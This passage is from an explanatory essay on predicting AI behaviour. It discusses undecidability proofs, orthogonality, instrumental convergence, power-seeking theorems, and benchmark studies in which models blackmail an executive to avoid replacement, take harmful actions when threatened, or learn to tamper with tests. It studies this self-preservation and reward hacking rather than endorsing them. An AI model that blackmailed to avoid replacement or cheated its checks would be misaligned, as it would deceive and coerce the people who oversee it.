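He also makes two claims that the proof does not support. The first is a rule of thumb that surprise, by which he means how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. But in noughts and crosses, even an enormous difference in intelligence need not produce any surprise. The second claim is that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". But a developer who could rule out every harmful action wouldn't need to know which harmless one the system would take. The proof does not address whether she could rule them all out.

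### Vinge's wall and Bostrom's reply

Vinge himself made a much broader claim. In a 1993 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which were superhuman minds whose actions were unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that he was not at all sure of this, and made several predictions about a world with superintelligence. He expected the superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected some of their behaviour to follow from economic rationality. He also suggested, more boldly, that people could predict the general state of the world from the values of whoever creates the superintelligence. Its technology would be so powerful that the world would tend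 to settle into the state that maximises what those values favour. A forecaster would then need only a short list of plausible values, with one possible future for each. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, more modestly proposed that people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities.

Vinge and Bostrom were partly talking about different kinds of prediction. Vinge's writers needed exact predictions, because a novelist has to decide what the characters say and do. Bostrom predicted outcomes, relying on the same conditions as the novice at the chessboard but assuming a much larger margin of skill. His predictions are weakest on the system's goal, because a forecaster would need to know whose values will matter at the time and whether those people will succeed in giving them to the machine. His prediction about space also assumes that the system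 has a use for more matter and energy. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims.

Even if Bostrom is right about all of this, his predictions are too coarse for most practical purposes. For example, knowing how the universe will look in a million years doesn't help an administrator decide whether to lock the print server tonight.

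### A program that checks every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can write a checker that reads the code of any AI and reports, always correctly, whether it will ever harm anyone. With such a checker, people could rule out harm without predicting any particular action.

The argument starts from the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case which will happen. Suppose a program *H* could. Then a programmer could write another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program, uses *H* to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When *D* is given its own text, it runs forever if *H* outputs "halts" and halts if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot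 exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, runs *T* on *I* in isolation, and does something harmful once *T* has finished. So HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This is a special case of *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

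Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Predicting the machine's behaviour would then require predicting what any program might do. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, disputes this assumption. Engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and a system that could run them all would still have some reason for choosing which ones to run. A person with paper and pencil can also carry out any program in principle, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

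CSER is right that the assumption is about what the AI can do, while the forecast depends on what it tends to do. But current agents run programs that nobody checked beforehand, including code they just wrote or downloaded. Building AI without this ability, as CSER proposes, would make these agents much less useful.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to the properties that people care about. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. Two programs might compute the same answer, one in a millisecond and the other in an hour, but only the fast one is acceptable. Whether a machine behaves morally therefore depends partly on how it computes its answers, and Rice's theorem does not cover properties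 that depend on this. Such properties may still be impossible to check. Fox suspects that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine will stay contained, partly because it might persuade somebody to reprogram it.

Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that their result does not rule out approximate checkers, which are wrong in a small proportion of cases. They point out that billions of programs run every day without any formal guarantee of safety, although they doubt people can be as relaxed about superintelligence.

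### One program, run for a limited time

A developer only needs to know about one model in one harness. Rice proved that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs, but there may still be a proof for each program that interests her. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable.

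Particular programs can still be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, tiny programs for Turing's idealised computer that start with a blank tape, write as many symbols as a halting program of their size can, and then stop. A program with five internal states, found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When they published their article, about forty other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 a group of volunteers called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state program runs longer than the 1989 one before halting. People settled this case even though no general method exists, but it took them 35 years, and the programs were far smaller than any AI.

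A time limit makes a bigger difference. No method can always tell whether a program will ever halt, but you can find out whether it halts within a million steps by running it for that long. HaltHarm then stops being a problem, because if it has only an hour to run *T*, a checker can run *T* in isolation for an hour and see whether it finishes.

Current agents can have limits of this kind, because a language model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token of text and the harness can stop the agent after a fixed number of tokens. The developer can then find out whether the agent will use the password in that case by running it once in a replica, with the same random draws, before giving it access to the real systems.

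A model has too many possible outputs to check them all. If it can choose among 100,000 fragments at each point, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible outputs that are a thousand fragments long. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses chess to distinguish what is impossible to decide from what merely takes too long. Chess has around 10^44 positions, so a complete search would find the right move in each, but no computer could finish it. A developer likewise cannot check all of an agent's possible runs, so she has to test a sample and estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

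Gumbau Mezquita argues that time limits and finite hardware don't help for long, because a general AI would modify itself. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But this conclusion goes further than his theorem, which again rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, a program might only print a greeting, which it replaces each day with the next one on a fixed list of polite phrases. Its behaviour keeps changing, but anyone can prove that it will never print an insult. A proof would be much harder to find for an AI that rewrites large parts of itself in ways nobody chose, and his theorem is a good reason not to expect a general method for finding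 one.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, and proposes building systems only from operations already proved to be aligned. It also proposes that every system be guaranteed to halt after a finite number of steps. This could help someone design a new kind of AI, but it is little use for predicting an existing language model, because training produced the model's weights without any such proofs.

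### Whether anyone can predict a network without running it

Some processes have shortcuts. An astronomer, for example, can calculate where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram contrasts this with some *cellular automata*, which are rows of coloured cells that update at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some rules produce simple repetition, so anyone can work out a late row directly. With others, the only effective way to find the thousandth row seems to be to compute the 999 rows before it. Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*.

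If a neural network is irreducible in this sense, a forecaster can find out exactly what it will do only by running a copy, one input at a time. But this limit would apply only to exact predictions. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied cellular automata that are irreducible when one follows every cell. They replaced groups of cells with single, larger cells and looked for a rule that governed the larger ones. In some cases they found one that was simple enough to predict and reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the fine detail. Similarly, the temperature of an office is easy to predict even though the paths of its air molecules are not. Irreducible details therefore don't always prevent useful predictions, but these examples don't show which large-scale facts about an AI agent, if any, follow a simple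 rule.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks nobody will find such rules for a large neural network. In his view, the only theory of a network is the list of its billions of weights, and the only way to use it is to run the network on a particular input. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 test cases right, a user knows only that those 120 entries are correct. An ordinary calculator is different because engineers can prove that its method works for any two numbers.

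Worden goes too far when he denies that anyone can deduce a general property of a network over a whole set of inputs. If a small network computes only 2*x* − *y* and both inputs are between 0 and 1, its output must be between −1 and 2. We can deduce this for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Researchers can calculate such bounds for bigger networks too, but the bounds tend to become too wide to be useful as the network grows. Worden's table is also a worst case, because he assumes its entries are unrelated. Training changes weights together to improve a network's answers on many examples, so it can produce regularities that such a table would lack. It is still an open question whether those regularities are simple enough for people to find and rely on, and the number of weights does not settle it.

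Worden's own solution is to surround the neural network with ordinary software that engineers do understand and that can veto whatever the network proposes, so that they don't have to predict the network itself. The software would limit the network as rails limit a steam locomotive, because engineers who assess a locomotive's safety don't need to consider what it would do on a beach. He argues that for an agent that sends emails and hires people, the software would need a model of human society as well as of the physical world, to recognise a harmful message before it goes out. Such a model would be far harder to build and prove correct than a railway track.

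## Why capability alone does not tell what a system will do

When a company replaces its agent with a far more capable model, the administrator can expect the new agent to find contracts faster and get past more obstacles. But she can't infer from its capability whether it is more or less likely to use a stray password, because skill at finding a way to the contract is as useful to an agent that keeps within the company's limits as to one that ignores them.

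### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalized this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, one for intelligence and one for goals, on which nearly every point is a possible agent.

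Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that this skill amounts to searching for the plan that best serves a goal, and that the same search works for any goal. For instance, the chess engine Stockfish would look just as far ahead if its scores were reversed so that it chose losing moves. Similarly, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi.

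The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system cannot store a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible. Anyone who rejects even this has to believe that there is some goal that no efficient program could have, even if a designer with unlimited time and resources tried to write one, and that is hard to believe of a goal like counting sand.

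The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. It therefore undermines both the inference that a very intelligent system must be kind and the inference that it must be hostile. But the administrator can't use it to estimate how likely her new agent is to have any particular goal.

### Whether greater understanding brings better values

Many people find the sand-counting superintelligence hard to take seriously because they think something that understood the world so well would surely see that some things matter more than sand. This objection requires both that enough intelligence leads to true moral beliefs and that such beliefs move whoever holds them to act.

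Bostrom points out that David Hume thought a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have moral beliefs that motivate it, but also another desire strong enough to override them. Or it might be brilliant at planning without ever forming those moral beliefs.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and he may have been right, but the man could still be an excellent planner. His planning ability and his odd preference matter more for predicting what he will do than whether he counts as rational.

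These replies show that a system can be intelligent without having good values, but not how often this happens in systems that people train. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it may be uncommon in language models, because they understand morality well. He considers a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its only aim. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

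This answer is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question. An agent might write a good essay on why employees shouldn't use other people's passwords and still use one during a task.

### Three routes to predicting a superintelligence

Bostrom did not conclude that a superintelligence would be wholly unpredictable. He described three partial routes to predicting what it would want:

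- *Design competence.* If designers can reliably build in a chosen goal, a forecaster who knows who they are and what they want can predict that the agent will pursue that goal.
- *Inheritance.* If engineers copy a particular human brain into software in fine detail, the copy may keep that person's motives, even after they make it more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives.
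- *Convergent instrumental reasons.* A forecaster who doesn't know the final goal may still be able to work out intermediate aims that would serve almost any goal.

A model trained on human text doesn't quite fit any of them. Its developers have intentions for it and often publish them, but they choose what training rewards rather than the goal itself, so the model may learn something other than what they intended. Their intentions are therefore evidence about the model's goals but don't reliably describe them.

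A model trained on human text inherits human traits in a looser sense than a copy of a human brain would, because it learns only from what people wrote. That text comes from a vast number of people who wanted different things, and it includes both codes of conduct and ransom notes. A forecaster can reasonably expect the model to behave in ways that some person might, and so not to be obsessed with sand, for example. But people in the training text have responded to threats like being replaced by pleading, bargaining, resigning themselves and taking revenge, so knowing that the model learned from them isn't enough to predict which it will do if someone threatens to replace it.

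Convergent reasons look more promising, because a forecaster can use them without reading goals from the weights. But according to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, they apply only to an agent that chooses actions for their expected consequences across many fields. The agent also needs a rough picture of its own situation, including that it runs on hardware, that people can switch the hardware off, and that the internet connects to more computers. A language model can easily state these facts, but it is less clear whether it plans consistently enough for them to affect its behaviour.

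### Aims that serve many goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea but thinks "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns, for example, because failing to would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

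His own *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gives five, with exceptions:

| Aim | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists next year can still work towards its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can carry on the work |
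| Keeping its final goals | An agent whose goals change will stop working for the present ones | Others will make a deal only if the agent commits itself to a new goal |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent can get reliable expert advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | Developing the technology and learning to use it costs more than it saves |
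| More resources | Most projects need energy, materials or computing power | Rivals already hold the resources, or they cost too much to obtain |

A small invented example shows how unrelated goals can favour the same first step. Three agents each start with one computer. The first has to search an archive for a contract, which would take it 30 hours. The second has to translate a company's manuals, which would take 100 hours, and the third has to test a long list of numbers for primes, which would take 1,000. Each could instead spend two hours obtaining nine more computers and then divide the work evenly among all ten. If the job takes *W* hours on one computer, this plan takes

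2 + *W*/10 hours.

The three jobs would then take 5, 12 and 102 hours. The agents want quite different things, but all of them should begin by getting more computers. If a job is short (*W* less than about 2.2 hours), however, an agent does better to start work at once.

A forecaster who knows only that the job is long can therefore predict that the agent would benefit from more computers, but not how it would get them. It might rent them, ask the administrator for them, or take over other people's machines with a stolen password. Bostrom himself acknowledges this limit on prediction.

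An agent also may not try to get something that would benefit it. Thorstad says that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, *goal realisation* (certain things would help achieve many goals) and *goal pursuit* (many agents would pursue those things). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The arithmetic about computers supports only goal realisation. An agent that wants its primes tested but also wants to stay within budget may keep using one machine for six weeks.

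Thorstad adds that the fear of AI taking over the world depends on an even stronger claim: that many agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Bostrom expects such extremes because even a modest goal can justify endless acquisition. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made them properly. But he says this holds only if the extra checking has no relevant downside for the agent and nothing else it could do is worth more. An agent that cared even slightly about leaving other people's property alone would have a reason to stop. The disagreement is therefore about what else the agent values, and how strongly, which the list of convergent aims does not specify.

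### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives part of this argument a mathematical form. It describes the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later.

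In their main example, the agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or it can go left or right into one of two small rooms. In the right-hand room it can choose between two states and stay in either for ever. The left-hand room also has two states, but it can stay in only one of them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

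*V*\* is the most reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Power is how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of ½, because the agent collects one random reward forever. In the right-hand room the power is ⅔, because the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. The state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power between these, about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

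The theorem doesn't depend on these random numbers. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right the best choice. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left. A similar argument shows that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown for an agent that maximises its average reward over the very long run.

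The effect also appears in a simpler case, where an agent can end up in one of four situations: switched off, contract found, manuals translated or primes tested. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these in 24 different orders, and being switched off gets the top reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on. With *k* alternatives to being switched off, the fraction is *k*/(*k* + 1). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that at least three-quarters of reward arrangements favour avoiding shutdown in a small environment like the one with two rooms. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

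These results apply to optimal policies in a finite world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, and they note that these are not equally likely because designers try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they leave open when power-seeking, in their sense, takes power away from anyone else.

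Thorstad thinks that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled is little help in predicting what a trained agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these outcomes would make him a criminal. But his honesty isn't luck, because his upbringing didn't give him his values at random, and training doesn't give an agent its values at random either.

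He also shows that the count depends on how one defines the states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three jobs to finish, the highest reward is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, so most reward functions now favour giving up work. Either people can make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see its states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

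Dreamland is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting, but it doesn't affect the simpler reason an agent has to avoid shutdown, which is that it has a job to finish. An agent that cared only about finishing its job would have this reason even if there were a million ways to be off. Whether an agent acts on the reason depends on what else it has learned to value, such as stopping when told to.

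### Different models in the same scenario

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when they have such a reason. In its best-known scenario, an agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that the company is about to replace it. It also learns an executive's secret, which it could use as blackmail to prevent the replacement, though nobody tells it to.

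Later researchers have run the same scenario on newer models, with very different results. *TrustMI* (2026) reports a version in which six open models had an explicit goal and faced replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 per cent of runs, and the other five never did. The samples were small, so the true rate for each of those five could be as high as 13 per cent, still far below Qwen's. One of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, has more than twice as many weights as Qwen, although it is older. A weaker model may score zero because it fails to notice that the secret is useful, rather than because it avoids causing harm.

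Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. *TrustMI* also adjusted how far Qwen trusted its user. As the adjustment was turned up from its lowest setting, the rate of harmful actions rose from 8 to 92 per cent, then fell to 48 per cent at the highest. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with no stated goal chose blackmail in 11 of 60 runs. When one sentence in its standing instructions gave it the goal of putting results above ethics, it chose blackmail in 23 of 60. With the same goal in another part of the prompt, it did so in only 14. Three other goals in the standing instructions led to blackmail in a combined 19 of 180 runs, a lower rate than with no goal. The researchers tried several combinations, so one might stand out partly by chance, but the sentence plainly did not make the model more capable.

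In another replication, reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several companies' models refused both to blackmail the executive and to pass confidential files to a competitor. Some answers were cut off by the length limit, but the model seemed to be refusing in those too. The researchers conclude that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Descriptions of a famous test can end up in the training text of later models, which may then learn which behaviour is expected.

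Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, call the original scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived". They wrote 35 new ones, set in seven industries, in which an agent does simple office work and comes across two things in its emails and documents. One is a threat to one of Bostrom's five convergent aims, such as a plan to cut its access to data. The other is an opportunity to do something harmful about it. Neither comes with a ticking clock. They ran each scenario 25 times with each of ten models, and then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Another AI model judged the results, and agreed fairly well with a human expert on a sample of 105. These are the percentages of runs with harmful behaviour for six of the models:

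| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all ten as frontier models, but the highest rate is about three hundred times the lowest. They suggest that larger models in the same family are safer, because GPT-5.4 did better than its mini version, which did better than nano. Google's two models don't fit this pattern, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash.

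The table is also a rough test of instrumental convergence. If agents act on convergent reasons, a threat to their aims should make them behave worse. Adding a threat on top of the opportunity nearly doubled the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 nano. All the models in the table faced the same reasons, so a forecaster who knew only those reasons could not have predicted which models would act on them.

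Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each model, in its written reasoning, noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that acting would be wrong, and justified its choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this in 99.8 per cent of responses, and Gemini 3 Flash in 30 per cent. Such reasoning isn't a reliable guide to which models are safe. The difference between Claude and Gemini fits the idea that moral understanding makes models behave better, but GPT-5.4 mini and nano showed even less such reasoning than Gemini 3 Flash and misbehaved far less often.

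One of the original results is hard to explain by convergent reasons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Lynch and colleagues found models using blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals. An agent that cared only about its goal would have little reason to stop a successor that shared it. The article explains the blackmail as a response to a threat to the models themselves. The models may also be doing what many characters in their training text would do, in which case inheritance from that text would predict the blackmail better than instrumental reasoning does.

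Researchers have criticised the whole line of research on AI "scheming". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that the experiments don't resemble real conditions and can't show how common such behaviour is outside the laboratory. *SchemeArena* (2026), itself a set of stress tests, warns that its own rates can't show this either.

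A contrived scenario can still show that two models differ, because both face the same scenario. The comparison fails if one model is quicker to suspect a test. This could happen, because *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when its private notes treated the situation as real. Some of the gap between models may therefore come from how readily each one suspects a test. Capability alone would still not predict behaviour, because a forecaster would have to find out separately how suspicious each model is.

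### Whether capable systems act coherently

Arguments from instrumental convergence also assume that a capable system consistently pursues a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether, when a model fails, it does so in the same way each time.

They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 13 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first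 model and 1 for the second. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should make errors like the first model's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, taking at least 30 samples for most questions. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

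The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as scattered or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, they came closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. This suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

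Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this. For example, it can't send an email ten times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, however, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance stays at 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The model is no more erratic than before, but it makes fewer consistent mistakes.

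The measure also treats rare misconduct as incoherent, however deliberate it is. Score a run 1 if the agent uses the stolen password and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If the agent uses it in a fraction *p* of runs, the average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 1 − *p*.

An agent that uses the password in 15 of 1,000 runs therefore has an incoherence of 98.5 per cent, yet it might carry out a careful plan from start to finish in each of those 15. By the same formula, Qwen's 76 per cent rate in the blackmail scenario gives an incoherence of only 24 per cent. An agent can be inconsistent between runs without being muddled within them, and it can do serious harm in a single well-planned run.

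Both kinds of inconsistency make it harder for a forecaster to predict exactly what a model will do. If models are inconsistent within a run, she should also trust predictions based on their goals less, including predictions that they will seek resources or resist shutdown. If they are inconsistent only between runs, she can still use those predictions for the runs in which the model pursues the goal, but she has to measure how often that happens.

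Hägele and colleagues say their conclusion could reverse if training rewards something other than what people want. They saw no meaningful gap between the two in their own tests, because the questions had clear right answers. Where there is a gap, a better-trained model will more reliably do what was rewarded instead of what people wanted. They worry that this bias would come to dominate as other sources of error shrink, so that very capable models would fail consistently, in whatever direction their training had mistakenly rewarded.

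## How training and its environments shape goals

Developers usually train a language model first to continue text, then to answer as a particular character, and finally to complete tasks. Each stage scores the model's outputs, not its goals, so a forecaster has to work out which goals this scoring tends to produce.

### Learning from text

The first stage, *pretraining*, uses a vast amount of text from the internet. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that comes next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −ln *p*. A probability of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the text is a charity's newsletter or a fraudster's email.

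A model can keep the penalty low on both only if it can imitate both writers. Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that a model learns to simulate all kinds of human writers during pretraining. This stage doesn't determine which of them the model will imitate when someone gives it a task.

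### Training a character

In the second stage, developers train the model to answer as one character, the helpful assistant that users know as ChatGPT or Claude. Evans's best guess is that the model builds this character out of what it learned about people in pretraining. He points out that highly capable, reliably helpful AIs are rare in the pretraining text. Most of the AIs in it are older, weaker language models or science fiction characters, who often turn bad.

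Some developers start from a written description of the character they want a model to have, called a constitution. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes one such method and applies it to three small open models, using 11 different characters. The researchers first write the constitution by hand. Then they generate pairs of answers to the same prompts and train the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable. Finally, they generate the model's reflections on its own character and train it on that text.

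This stage rewards answers that fit the character in the situations the developers thought to include, but it doesn't determine what the model will do in others. A constitution might require the assistant to respect the limits its employer sets, and the examples might show it declining to read a colleague's private letters. Neither settles whether the assistant will use an administrator's password that it finds in a settings file forty steps into a search for a contract.

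### Reinforcement learning on tasks

The third stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score may come from human feedback, another AI's feedback or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. All three reduce what people want to something much simpler, often a single number.

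Suppose the trainers give an agent one point for delivering the right contract. The agent gets the point whether it asks for access or uses a stray password it finds. If using the password works more often than asking, training will make the agent use it more, although nobody meant to teach this. And if the point depends only on the file's name, the agent can also get it by renaming a blank document. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

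A model can pick up reward hacking from very few examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models a mathematical puzzle and access to the program that tested their answers, so they could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. The researchers could check the mathematics separately, which let them count the cheating exactly. When 1 per cent of the worked examples used in training before reinforcement learning contained cheating, the models learned to cheat. The cheating came back during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

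### Many goals fit the same rewards

Even if a grader never makes a mistake, its scores do not determine an agent's goals. Two agents that choose the same actions in every training situation get the same score, whatever they would do in other situations. Suppose an agent will later meet ten new kinds of situation, with two possible actions in each. A perfect training record is compatible with all 2^10, or 1,024, patterns of behaviour in those situations. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the evidence does not determine which of several explanations is right.

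Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some of the 1,024 patterns much more easily than others. A forecaster needs to know which ones, but for a long time researchers had little evidence beyond small experiments with video games.

The best-known experiment is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

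The agent had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralisation*. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and "go right" seems to have been easier to learn. The researchers expect this to be common, because a substitute goal may depend on simpler features than the intended one or give the agent feedback more often.

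They also wanted a way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. Let τ be the path an agent takes through a level. They compare two probabilities:

- *p*_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the agent were pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing
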